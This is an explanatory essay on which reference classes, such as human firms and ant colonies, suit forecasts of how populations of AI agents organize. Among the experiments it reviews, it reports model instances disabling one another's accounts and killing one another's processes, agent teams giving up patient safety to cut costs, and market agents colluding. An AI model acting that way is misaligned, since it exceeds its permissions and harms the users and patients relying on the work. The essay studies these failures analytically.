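# Choosing reference classes when forecasting how populations of AI agents will organize

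## What is being forecast, and what a reference class is

Companies now run large numbers of AI agents, which are programs that act on their own for long stretches, and these agents increasingly interact with one another as well as with people. There are few direct precedents for how such populations will organize, so forecasters usually start from something better known, such as a business firm, an ant colony, a community of microbes, a market, or the web of software packages that rely on one another's code. The set of past cases a forecaster uses to form a starting expectation is called the reference class. The choice of class affects the forecast, since forecasters will expect managers if they start from firms but not if they start from ant colonies.

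### Agents, instances and populations

An AI agent is an AI model running with tools and a goal, able to take many steps on its own. Definitions vary, but Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* similarly defines an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The tools let the model act, for instance by running code or sending a message. In the loop, it takes an action, reads the result and picks the next action, until it treats the job as done or someone stops it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* dates the company's move from chatbots to coding agents to around 2025. Anthropic's current agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. When agents delegate to other agents, someone or something has to decide which agent does what.

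An instance is one running copy of a model. Instances of the same model share weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds to an input. But they can have different instructions and memories, so two instances might respond almost identically to the same situation yet have quite different information about their work.

A population is a large set of agents that can affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them as a group. Commercial chatbots are not a population, however many there are, because they serve billions of users without influencing one another at all, as Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*. Moltbook, a social network on which a large number of agents post, comment and vote, does have a population, though public records do not show how far those agents decide for themselves and how far their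 users steer them. Definite population sizes come from experiments. Piao and colleagues, whose work Lee and colleagues review, ran a simulated society of 10,000 agents and saw opinion in it polarize.

Lee and colleagues define "society" more narrowly. They exclude a coding team with a planner, executors and a reviewer, because every member exists to serve one collective goal. A large team of that sort is still a population, and companies build many of them, so a forecaster has reason to care about both such teams and societies.

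### What a forecaster wants to know

One question is whether members will specialize and keep their specialties. In an experiment by Takata and colleagues, which Lee and colleagues describe, agents with identical starting conditions drifted into distinct roles through interaction, so a division of labour can appear without anyone assigning it. A related question is whether some agents will direct others. A population without such a hierarchy can coordinate through stigmergy, in which agents respond to traces left in a shared environment, with no direct messages or orders. Wroblewski (2026), in *Crazy Agent Scale*, reports a similar case from Clement Pang, who spent six months building a system for running many agents together. Pang's agents began to organize themselves around a shared document once they could all read and edit it.

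A forecast of cooperation or conflict has to name the parties involved. Language-model agents competing in simulated markets have divided the market among themselves without being told to, and this cooperation among sellers is collusion from the buyers' point of view. Correlated failure means that many members of a population fail at the same time for the same reason. The risk is highest in a monoculture, a population whose members share a component, because any flaw in that component is present in every member. A forecast can also be about whether a population grows or collapses, and it may collapse simply because a company stops paying for the computers.

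Each forecast needs to be specific enough that events can show whether it was right. An example is the forecast that most agents on a named platform will take their tasks from another agent by the end of next year. "The agents will cooperate" is too vague, because almost any outcome would fit it.

### The outside view

The standard example of using a reference class is about writing a textbook. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls a team he assembled in Israel in the 1970s to develop a high-school course on judgment and decision making. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft to the Ministry of Education, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the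 team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox estimated that about 40 percent had never finished. Of those that had, he could think of none that took less than seven years or more than ten. Asked how Kahneman's team compared, he placed it slightly below average. The team continued anyway and finished eight years later, but the ministry had lost interest by then and nobody ever used the book.

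Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky called these two ways of thinking the inside view and the outside view. Taking the inside view means forecasting from the details of the case, such as the plan, the chapters already written and the pace so far. Taking the outside view means forecasting from the record of similar cases. Fox had both kinds of knowledge but had never connected them, and his private estimate was as hopeful as everyone else's. The outside view supplies a baseline, which is the prediction one would make knowing only the case's category. The forecaster then adjusts that baseline up or down for the particulars of the case.

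The story is weak evidence. The statistics were one man's recollection, and they have changed in the retelling. An earlier printed version, quoted in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, gives an even chance of failure, while later ones, including the 2023 interview that Conversable Economist reproduces, give 40 percent. Kahneman says the forecast's accuracy was surely a fluke. Experiments provide better evidence. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) describes one in which new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84 percent of their peers. A second group first answered questions about their own entrance scores and those of their peers, and their average rating was 20 percent lower, though still overconfident.

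Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large infrastructure projects, sets out reference class forecasting as a procedure with three steps:

1. Identify a class of similar past projects, broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough that its members really are comparable.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class from credible data.
3. Compare the project at hand with that distribution, and so arrive at its most likely outcome.

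According to the *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), 20 to 30 past projects are typically enough to start with, and more are better. In Flyvbjerg's database, rail projects cost on average 44.7 percent more than forecast. A planner with a rail estimate of 100 million would therefore start from about 145 million, without having to predict what will cause the overrun, and then ask whether this project is riskier than most.

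Flyvbjerg concedes that the method may miss outcomes that have no historical precedent, and that the right class is harder to find when the technology is new and unfamiliar. Both weaknesses apply to forecasts about AI agents.

### The reference class problem

Even with plentiful data, choosing a class would be difficult, because any case belongs to many classes at once and its odds can differ depending on which one is used. John Venn described this reference class problem in the nineteenth century, and Hans Reichenbach took it up in the twentieth.

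In Flyvbjerg's figures on demand forecasts, 84 percent of rail projects had passenger forecasts that were off by more than 20 percent in either direction, and 50 percent of road projects had traffic forecasts that were off by that much. A planned guided busway, on which buses run along their own track, could be counted as either rail or road. The choice affects both the estimated chance of a large error and the correction to the forecast. On average, rail passengers came in 51.4 percent below forecast and road traffic 9.5 percent above, so a forecast of 10,000 daily users would be corrected to 4,860 with rail as the class and 10,950 with road. Both sets of statistics are sound, and more data of either kind would not help the planner choose between them.

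Reichenbach's advice was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Here that would mean other guided busways, if there were enough of them. Narrowing a class soon leaves too few cases. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by an experienced forecaster, illustrates this with the question of how long Kim Jong Un will live. Life expectancy for North Korean men is 68. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. The most relevant class seems to be dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Qaddafi after he gave up his nuclear programme, but Kim is its only member.

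Philosophers usually treat the reference class problem as a difficulty for frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency within some class. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the rival interpretations of probability have their own versions of it, including the one on which probabilities are degrees of belief. So calling a forecast a personal judgment doesn't avoid the problem, because the judgment still depends on how the forecaster classifies the case.

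How someone classifies a case depends on what they think drives it. As *Multitudinous outside views* puts it, reference classes "depend on models of the world". For example, a demographer might treat a case as one about a man in his thirties, while a political scientist treats the same case as one about a regime. Much of the dispute over which class is right for AI comes from differences of this kind. They are also one reason Kahneman, in the 2023 interview, suggested consulting several classes and thinking harder where their forecasts differ.

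### Counting cases and borrowing a model

People use comparisons in two ways, and they often confuse them because the same sentence can express either. One way is to count past cases. Flyvbjerg treats a new rail project as one more member of a collection of finished projects and uses the frequency of overruns in that collection as the baseline. He does not need to know why railways overrun. The other way is to borrow a causal model. Someone who says that AI agents will organize like an ant colony is claiming that a mechanism at work in colonies will also work among agents. There is no collection of agent populations in which to count how many turned out colony-like, but a single well-understood kind of system is enough to borrow a model from.

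Most comparisons for AI agents borrow from other kinds of cases. Counting outcomes requires at least a couple of dozen finished cases of the same kind, and few agent populations have run long enough to show how they turn out. Under Lee and colleagues' strict definition, the class is empty, because in their view no valid society of AI agents exists yet. Some of the most advanced agents also work where outsiders cannot observe them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* opens by acknowledging that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI labs.

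Forecasters go wrong when they use something like firms as a model for AI agents and then treat a frequency among firms as a probability for agents. Nearly all large firms have managers, but that doesn't make it almost certain that a large population of agents will have them. Nearly all the uncertainty is about whether agents resemble firms in the respects that produce managers. Data on more firms would clarify how firms work, but would not reduce that uncertainty.

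### When an analogy holds

Philosophers of science have long asked what makes a borrowed model trustworthy, and Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) sets out the main answers. An analogy uses known similarities between a familiar system, the source, and the system in question, the target, to support a further similarity that nobody has confirmed. For example, Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might have life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

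Adding up similarities in this way is a poor guide to the strength of an analogy. Bartha gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but the argument for life is stronger for ancient Mars because cold makes life less likely.

In 1966, Mary Hesse argued that the features shared by source and target must be causally connected, within the source, to the feature that the argument predicts. She also held that the target must not have been shown to lack the source's essential properties or causal relations. Her account further required observable similarities between the two, a condition that Bartha rejects. The history of heat illustrates the condition about essential properties. Physicists modelled heat conduction on fluid flow,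 and the model was very fruitful. They later discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved, which made the analogy unacceptable by Hesse's standard.

Bartha accepts Hesse's general approach but thinks it is too strict. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed rods would attract lightning, because lightning shared twelve other properties with laboratory electricity. He knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction to points, but his argument was still good. Bartha sets two looser conditions. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the predicted one. This connection can be a cause, a correlation or a mathematical proof. The second, potential for generalization, requires some reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference between source and target.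 Which differences are critical depends on the prediction, so a comparison that supports one prediction may be useless for another.

Predictions about organization nearly always rely on a causal connection between the features two cases share and the feature being predicted. For causal connections, Hesse and Bartha both require, roughly, that the shared features cause the predicted one and that no known difference between the cases blocks it. A structural analogy is a comparison based on shared causes of behaviour rather than surface likeness.

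Passing the test does not give a forecaster a numerical probability, which has to come from somewhere else. Bartha notes that people who call a conclusion plausible may mean that it has some degree of probability or only that it deserves investigation, and that a great many analogies are meant to show only the second.

A convenient test case is Pang's advice to builders, recorded in Wroblewski's notes, to organize agents like a company, with specialists. People in companies specialize largely because skills take years to acquire and nobody can acquire them all. That cause is missing for instances of one model, which have the same skills from the start, and a specialist among Pang's agents is just an instance with its own instructions. But another cause may carry over, because separate information seems useful even when skills are identical. Pang reports that code-reviewing agents that never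 saw the discussion behind a piece of code regularly spot an option the original agent had not considered. Agent populations could therefore have specialists much as companies do, though for a different reason, and perhaps far less permanent ones, since changing an agent's specialty takes only new instructions.

### Six features to check

To judge several comparisons by the same standard, a forecaster needs a fixed list of causes to look for. Six features affect how a population organizes, and they differ a good deal between firms, insect colonies, microbial communities, markets and software ecosystems.

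- Goal sharing is how far members work toward, or earn rewards for, the same result. Where it is high, members have little reason to cheat one another. Where it is low, cooperation needs some other support.
- Member similarity is how alike members are in what they would do in the same situation. Similar members can predict one another easily, and they also tend to make the same mistakes.
- The unit of selection is whatever people or circumstances keep, copy or discard according to its success: the single agent, the team or the whole population. Selection among single agents can favour those that do well at their team's expense, while selection among teams favours agents that help their team.
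- Communication cost is what one member spends, in time, money and lost detail, to inform another. High costs favour decisions on the spot by whoever already has the information.
- Enforcement is a matter of who can assign work, punish a member or stop it. The enforcer may stand outside the population, as a company does when it can shut down any of its agents although no agent has authority over another.
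- Entry and exit covers how fast and how cheaply members come and go. A company can start another instance of a model far more quickly than it can hire and train an employee.

Two of the six features match properties that Lee and colleagues use to define a society. Their "individualized objectives" are the opposite of shared goals, and their "rules and governance" correspond to enforcement. Their other two properties, autonomy and scale, are already part of the definitions of an agent and a population. Their list does not include member similarity or entry and exit, which are probably the features on which AI agents differ most from people.

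The importance of each feature depends on the outcome being forecast, as Bartha's account suggests. Correlated failure depends mostly on how similar the members are, so a firm with a varied staff is a weak guide to how a population of identical instances will fail. The same firm may be a reasonable guide to hierarchy, which depends more on enforcement and on how easily members can communicate.

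## Human firms

Pang's advice to organize agents like a company relies on a comparison with human firms. Economists have spent nearly ninety years explaining why firms exist and why they have managers, so a forecaster can check whether the causes they found also apply to AI agents.

### Why firms exist

In a market, changing prices steer production without anyone in charge. Inside a firm, someone gives instructions instead. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase borrowed a description of firms as "islands of conscious power" in an ocean of unconscious cooperation, and asked why firms exist if prices already coordinate production so well.

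His answer was that using a market has costs. *The Nature of the Firm*, a later commentary under the same title, names two of them: finding out the relevant prices, and negotiating contracts that cover every contingency. A magazine that needs drawings every week can look for an illustrator and agree on a fee each time, or hire one and tell them what to draw. Hiring makes sense when giving instructions costs less than repeated bargaining.

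The same reasoning explains what limits a firm's size. A firm gains by taking on another task only while organizing it internally costs less than buying it from outside. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites Frank Knight's 1933 observation that the prospect of monopoly profit gives firms a reason to expand without limit. Coase and others replied that coordination gets harder as a firm grows. Later economists added more specific obstacles, including managers' pursuit of their own interests and the difficulty of passing on knowledge.

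Oliver Williamson made Coase's paper the foundation of what economists now call transaction cost economics, according to AcaWiki's *The nature of the firm*. *Transformative AI and Firms* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2025) summarizes Williamson's work as examining the features of each transaction and how firms reduce the hazards of contracting. Suppose a parts maker buys a mould that fits only one carmaker's doors. Once the parts maker has paid for the mould, the carmaker can demand a lower price for the parts, because the mould has no other use. No contract covers every such dispute, but if the carmaker owns the parts maker, a manager can settle it with an order.

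Coase and Williamson explain which work a firm does itself and which it buys. Their theories are relevant to whether AI agents will mostly take instructions inside one company or trade with the agents of other companies. They don't explain why a firm would need several levels of managers.

### Why firms have layers

Luis Garicano proposed in 2000 that managers exist to save experts' time. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) reviews his model. In the model, each worker takes on one problem per unit of time, say a week, can solve a share z of problems alone, and brings the rest to a manager. Each request takes a fraction h of the manager's week, whether or not the manager knows the answer.

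With n workers, the manager receives n(1 − z) requests and spends hn(1 − z) weeks on them. The manager has only one week, so hn(1 − z) = 1, and therefore

n = 1 / (h(1 − z)).

If workers solve 80 percent of problems alone and each request for help takes a tenth of a week of the manager's time, one manager can serve 1/(0.1 × 0.2) = 50 workers. Raising z, the share of problems workers solve alone, to 90 percent doubles the number to 100 because they ask for help less often. Reducing the time each request takes has a similar effect. The table keeps z at 80 percent and assumes a manager who can solve 95 percent of problems. It compares the team's weekly output with what the same people would produce if everyone, including the manager, worked alone.

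| Share of a week per request (h) | Workers per manager | Problems solved as a team | Problems solved working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 500 | 475 | 401 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 47.5 | 41 |
| 0.9 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 5.4 |

In the last row, answering a question takes nearly as long as doing the work, so the manager would be more useful as an ordinary worker. With these numbers, the group produces more without a manager once h rises above about 0.79.

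Garicano also showed that in the best arrangement, workers learn the common problems, managers learn the rarer ones, and no two layers learn the same thing. In his proof, if managers knew some common problems and workers knew equally many rare ones, the two groups could swap that knowledge. Training costs and output would stay the same, but workers would ask fewer questions. Economists call this management by exception. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) quotes Alfred Sloan, then head of General Motors, describing it in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

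More layers let one person at the top support more workers. Suppose a firm has one boss, its middle managers can solve everything up to the 95th percentile of difficulty, and h is 0.1. The boss has time for ten requests a week, which is how many reach the top from 200 workers after the middle managers have handled the rest. Those workers send 40 requests a week to the middle layer, enough to occupy four managers. At h = 0.01, the same five people could support 2,000 workers.

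Faster communication can remove layers from a firm or add them, depending on what else can change. If the firm stays at 200 workers, the boss could handle all 40 requests in less than half a week at h = 0.01, and the middle managers would become unnecessary. But firms can also grow and change what they teach their workers. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg show that a fall in h then leads to more layers, because workers can know less and ask more when each request takes less of a manager's time. Making knowledge easier to acquire has the opposite effect, since workers who know more have less need of managers. Some evidence from real firms fits the model. French firms that grow by adding a layer of management tend to cut the knowledge and pay of employees in the existing layers.

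Of the two costs, the cost of knowledge falls more for AI agents. A company pays once to train a model, and every instance then has all the knowledge in the weights. Chatterji and colleagues point out that this includes tacit knowledge, which experts use but cannot put into words, because copying weights requires no explanation. Ide and Talamàs put AI agents into Garicano's model and conclude that a firm would never staff both layers with the same AI, because the manager could solve only the problems its workers had already solved. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) presents a related model in which the hierarchy collapses into a single layer of fully knowledgeable workers if the automation available to them covers enough problems and takes little enough of their time.

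So Garicano's reason for having managers doesn't apply to identical instances. It could apply if a company used a cheap model for routine work and passed the hard cases to an expensive one. Instances with separate information could also have reason to consult one another, as Pang's code reviewers suggest. Garicano's model also leaves out much of what managers do. The problems in it are independent, so nobody has to divide up a large job, make the pieces fit or settle a disagreement. If agent populations need managers, they probably need them for this kind of work.

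### Firms made of copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines companies that fill every job with AI systems able to do basically anything a person can. He thinks copying these systems will change firms far more than the intelligence of any single one will. He gives himself only a 25 percent chance of being roughly right.

Patel argues that a firm that now struggles to hire one outstanding engineer could run a million copies of that engineer, limited only by computing power, and could copy a whole team that had worked well together. He also argues that although Google's chief executive cannot personally supervise some 200,000 employees, copies of an AI chief executive could replace all 30,000 middle managers and review every product. He expects this to remove the conflict between employees' interests and the firm's interests.

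The copies would then pool what they learned. A central model could absorb their experience through summaries, through shared internal representations (the numbers a model computes with, rather than text), or through direct edits to its weights. Patel expects almost no miscommunication as a result. He draws on Coase to argue that firms should become much larger if organizing work internally becomes much cheaper. He adds that a successful AI firm could copy itself into a new industry, which human firms cannot do because nobody can clone a workforce and its culture.

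Hadfield and Koh give the argument some support. They suggest that the obstacles to unlimited firm growth come from human traits, such as slow speech and a dislike of work. They also describe a model in which falling organizational costs help shift an economy suddenly from many specialized firms to a few that operate across many industries.

Patel's argument is weakest in its use of Coase. A firm's size depends on the cost of organizing work internally compared with the cost of buying it, and AI agents could reduce both. Hadfield and Koh expect agents that check prices and research products to remove much of the friction in markets. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that AI could make opportunism less of a risk, which would weaken Williamson's reason for bringing work inside the firm. If the cost of outside contracts fell faster than the cost of internal coordination, firms would shrink. Patel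 gives good reasons to expect internal costs to fall, but not to expect them to fall further than market costs.

He also doubts that one firm would absorb the whole economy. A company's internal plans can drift from what customers want, and profits and losses correct them only if there is a market outside the company.

### What copying does not remove

Patel describes near-lossless sharing among future systems. For present agents, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that passing on context takes about as much work as acting on it. That puts Garicano's h close to 1, as in the last row of the table, where the manager does more good working alone. Anthropic makes this as a general remark, without measurements, and the ratio surely varies by task. But it suggests that although copying has made knowledge in the weights almost effortless to share,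 sharing what an instance learns on the job still takes substantial work.

Attention is limited too. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, as in a hiring decision. The facts that all four agents had pointed to the wrong option, and the right choice depended on facts that only one member or another had. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. For most models, groups were right in only 17 to 36 percent of 400 trials per model, because members didn't share what only they knew or dropped it once the others agreed. Human groups make the same mistake. But groups running the newer Mythos 5 were right about 85 percent of the time, so better models may remove much of this problem.

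A firm that copies whatever succeeds also has to know what succeeded. Economists have studied this credit assignment problem mainly because people may shirk if nobody can tell their contributions apart. Developers may be able to build agents that don't want to shirk, as Hadfield and Koh note, but that solves only part of the problem. If eighty agents write a program together and it fails, nobody can tell from the failure alone which agents made the bad choices. The problem is much smaller when someone can check each result separately, as with a list of reported bugs.

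Copies can also receive conflicting instructions. In another Anthropic experiment, three instances of one model each had orders to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. Instances of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly killed the others' processes. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of 120 runs eventually ended in a truce, but most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The instances had different goals despite their identical weights, because the goals came from their instructions. In a firm, the three could usually have asked a common boss, and in many of the runs that ended well the agents did ask for a human to step in.

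The most serious problem may be the owners' difficulty in getting AI agents to do what they want. Hadfield and Koh compare specifying an AI's goals to writing a contract, which can never cover every case. Human employees fill the gaps with shared norms, and it is uncertain whether agents will do the same. Patel concedes in a footnote that conflicts of interest would get worse at the top, between AI managers who know everything about the firm and shareholders who know almost nothing. Copying could add to the problem, because if thousands of managers are copies of one executive, a misunderstanding of what the owners want reaches every department, and no manager sees things differently enough to object.

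### Experiments with agent teams

Two experiments in the same Anthropic publication tested how agents coordinate on real software work. One measured whether agents find more security flaws working together than working separately. Anthropic gave 45 agents identical instructions to search 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic had independent agents search assigned sections of the code.

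With the Mythos Preview model, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The group therefore found about 9.9 flaws per million tokens, compared with 3.2 for the independent agents, but roughly half of its finds were outside the core code, where the independent agents weren't allowed to search. Counting only core code, the group found around 5 per million, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable.

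So freedom to choose where to look explains much of the difference, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from the benefit of talking. The methods did find different flaws, with only 12 in common. Agents in the group also built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw, though they all started with the same instructions. Takata and colleagues had seen a similar drift into roles.

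The other experiment involved work whose parts depend on one another. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Anthropic told some groups to form teams and cooperate, told others which kinds of team to form, and in the rest made one agent the CEO and told the others to take assignments from it. The instructions made little difference. All three sets led to bad games, with baffling controls and a pace too fast or too slow for people to follow.

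The generation of the model did matter. Anthropic measured how many proposed code changes were merged into the main version, and how much agents worked on files that others had also written. Agents running the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often edited the same files and abandoned many of their changes because of conflicts. In groups of 80, they proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively and completed few. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, but mainly by avoiding one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high completion rate with a relatively large amount of shared work.

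This result complicates forecasts based on human firms. An organization chart is supposed to change how people work together, but in this experiment naming a CEO had little effect, while replacing the model had a large one. Still, all the games were poor, so the experiment could hardly have shown that a CEO improves a good product. It also lasted only 12 hours.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a study of responsibility within teams, gives the firm comparison more support. It compared a single agent with a team of one manager who divided the job among eight coders. All the agents ran on the same Claude model. In one task, they built a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95 percent of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000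 per patient. No program could do both, so each team had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

Teams traded away more sepsis detection than single agents did. The share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams with Mythos Preview, about 35 points lower with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points lower or less with two less capable models. The researchers attribute this to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help because others are present. Agents with one piece of the program were less likely to test the whole program or to fix a danger they noticed outside their piece. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap.

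Srinivasan and colleagues then tried remedies that a human manager would recognize:

- Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped with three of the five models but unevenly with the other two.
- Having the manager write a safety document first helped modestly and inconsistently.
- Combining the lead and the document was the only remedy that reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent.
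- A group chat brought partial improvement with two models but was unreliable overall, and so was having agents review one another's work.

The results were less clear on a second task, a program for recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the results. The combined remedy worked again for every model except Opus 4.6. All the models were Anthropic's, and the researchers designed the goals to conflict, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about ordinary work.

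The difference in their roles helps explain why the safety lead succeeded and the CEO failed. Anthropic's CEO handed out assignments, but agents could already find work themselves. The safety lead was responsible for the finished product, a responsibility no coder otherwise had, and could act on it. Agent teams will probably need someone responsible for the finished product more than someone who assigns work.

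### OpenAI's agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The largest publicly described team of agents worked on whether the equations of fluid flow allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in theory. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents ran an unreleased model and took about 88 hours to find a proof that they do.

OpenAI divided its agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem into groups whose members could message one another. It asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. The group that succeeded had around 10,000 agents running at once. After a smaller team of nearly 100 solved a related problem, OpenAI's staff moved agents from other projects to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later, the staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful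 ideas from each group and pass them on. They also switched the agents to an improved version of the model partway through. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then turned the proof into a form that a computer could check.

Large firms make decisions like these when head office backs several approaches at once and shifts money to the one that looks best. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The work was expensive enough to justify direction, since executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

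Much less is public about what happened inside the group of 10,000. OpenAI mentions no roles or ranks and does not explain who divided up the mathematics. The agents sent 2.7 million messages on the problem, or eight to nine every second, so no single agent could have followed the whole discussion. Something must have determined which messages each agent read, perhaps a hierarchy, a set of smaller channels or a shared record of results. The agents may have had ranks that OpenAI didn't mention, particularly since other OpenAI agents had formed a hierarchy that July without anyone designing it. Although the case is good evidence that people direct large agent teams from above, it provides almost no evidence about how the agents organize below that level.

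### How well the comparison fits

Company-run agents most resemble a firm in enforcement. The company assigns the work and can stop any agent, much as an employer can. But while an employee obeys partly for fear of losing a salary, one agent controls another mainly through access to files and accounts. The safety lead could fix other agents' code because the researchers let it, and the agents fighting over a programming language locked each other out because they had the permissions to do so. Agents' permissions may therefore be more useful than their job titles for forecasting which agents will direct others.

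AI agents can share goals more fully than a firm's employees do, since they have no careers or families to put ahead of the job. There is therefore little reason to forecast shirking or office politics over promotion. But an agent's goal may cover only its own piece of the work, and that seems to have been enough to produce diffusion of responsibility. Forecasters can therefore use firms to predict failures caused by dividing up work, though firms are a poor guide to problems that arise from employees' private interests.

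Human firms and populations of AI agents differ most in how similar their members are. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. People with different training can catch one another's errors and teach one another, which is why the managers in Garicano's model are useful. Instances of the same AI model are less able to do either. The number of management layers in human firms is therefore a poor baseline for agents, though some form of supervision seems likely.

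Agents exchange text quickly, but relative to the speed at which they work, explaining a task may take them at least as long as it takes people. They are not yet the near-perfect sharers of information that Patel describes. Communication is the feature most likely to change the forecast, because the communication burden, h, would fall sharply if agents could share internal representations directly.

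Selection also acts on different units. Markets reward or bankrupt whole firms, and even a good firm cannot reproduce. An AI company can keep or discard a model, a set of instructions or a whole team design, and can copy what it keeps the same day. Anthropic's game experiment suggests that selecting among models currently improves coordination more than selecting among team designs.

Agents can join and leave an organization far faster than people can. OpenAI moved agents between problems and replaced the model they ran on within a single week. Reorganizing a firm requires retraining people and negotiating with them, which is partly why human hierarchies last for years. Any hierarchies among agents could last only as long as a project, so forecasters who use firms as a reference class should specify whether they expect agents to have managers at some point or the same agents to remain managers.

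## Insect colonies

An ant colony feeds, houses and defends its members without any ant giving orders, so it is the obvious alternative to the firm as a model for large populations of agents. Giansiracusa (2026) uses the comparison in *AI Colonies Are Coming*, arguing that the frontier of AI is now what a colony of models can accomplish together rather than what each can do alone.

A forecaster who compares AI agents to insect colonies could predict that the agents will put the group ahead of themselves and that they will divide up work without managers. In insects these traits have separate causes, so agents could have one without the other.

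### Why workers serve the colony

Most members of an ant colony are workers, which raise the queen's young and have few or no offspring of their own. This puzzled Charles Darwin, because an animal without offspring cannot pass on its helpfulness. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene that makes a worker help its relatives can still spread, because those relatives often carry the same gene and pass it on.

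*The evolution of eusociality* gives Hamilton's rule for a worker that helps a queen. Selection favours helping if

rb > c,

where r is the genetic relatedness of worker and queen, b is the number of extra offspring the queen has because of the help, and c is the number of offspring the worker gives up.

Suppose a worker gives up two offspring and the queen has three more as a result. If the worker and queen are ordinary full siblings, r is 0.5 and rb is 1.5, which is less than 2, so selection works against helping. If they are clones, r is 1 and rb is 3, so selection favours it. Selection would favour the same sacrifice between siblings only if the queen had more than four extra offspring, compared with more than two between clones.

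Relatedness, or r, here counts only genetic similarity beyond the population average, which is why members of a species don't sacrifice themselves for every stranger even though they share nearly all their genes. The rule describes which traits spread over generations and doesn't require ants to calculate anything. According to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, its most general form covers every case of natural selection, even those where r is zero, so how much it explains is open to dispute. The importance of relatedness itself seems fairly well established. A rival model appeared to show that sterile workers could evolve without it, but Liao, Rong and Queller (2015), in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, examined models of that kind more fully and found that relatedness does play a causal role.

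Selection also acts between colonies. A colony whose workers forage and nurse well raises more young queens and males than its neighbours, so traits that help the colony can spread even if they shorten workers' lives. This process is weaker in the many species whose workers can gain by breeding for themselves. Male ants, bees and wasps hatch from unfertilized eggs, so a worker that has never mated can still have sons.

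Colonies limit workers' reproduction through policing, in which workers eat one another's eggs or attack nestmates about to lay. For a long time the standard explanation was relatedness. If the queen mated only once, a worker is related to her sisters' sons by 0.375 and to her brothers by 0.25, so she should let her sisters breed. If the queen mated with many males, most workers are half-sisters. A worker's relatedness to the average nephew then falls towards 0.125, below the 0.25 for brothers, so she should stop other workers from breeding.

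Hammond and Keller (2004) tested this explanation on 50 species of ants, bees and wasps in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*. They found no significant link between relatedness and the share of males that were workers' sons. Workers were more closely related to workers' sons than to the queen's in 43 of the species, but in 30 of those 43 they produced less than 10 percent of the males. They conclude that harm to the colony must matter too, because workers that lay eggs and fight over rank spend less time foraging and caring for the young.

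Ant colonies can need policing even when their members are genetically near-identical. *Worker policing without genetic conflicts in a clonal ant* found that, in a species whose workers have no genetic reason to object to one another's offspring, workers still attack nestmates that start to reproduce alongside the existing breeders. These attacks can make the group more efficient. Clonal raider ants, another species, kill nestmates that breed out of step with the colony. In Rockefeller University's *Ant executions serve a higher purpose, research shows*, the biologist Daniel Kronauer compares this to an immune system destroying cancer cells.

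### How colonies coordinate without orders

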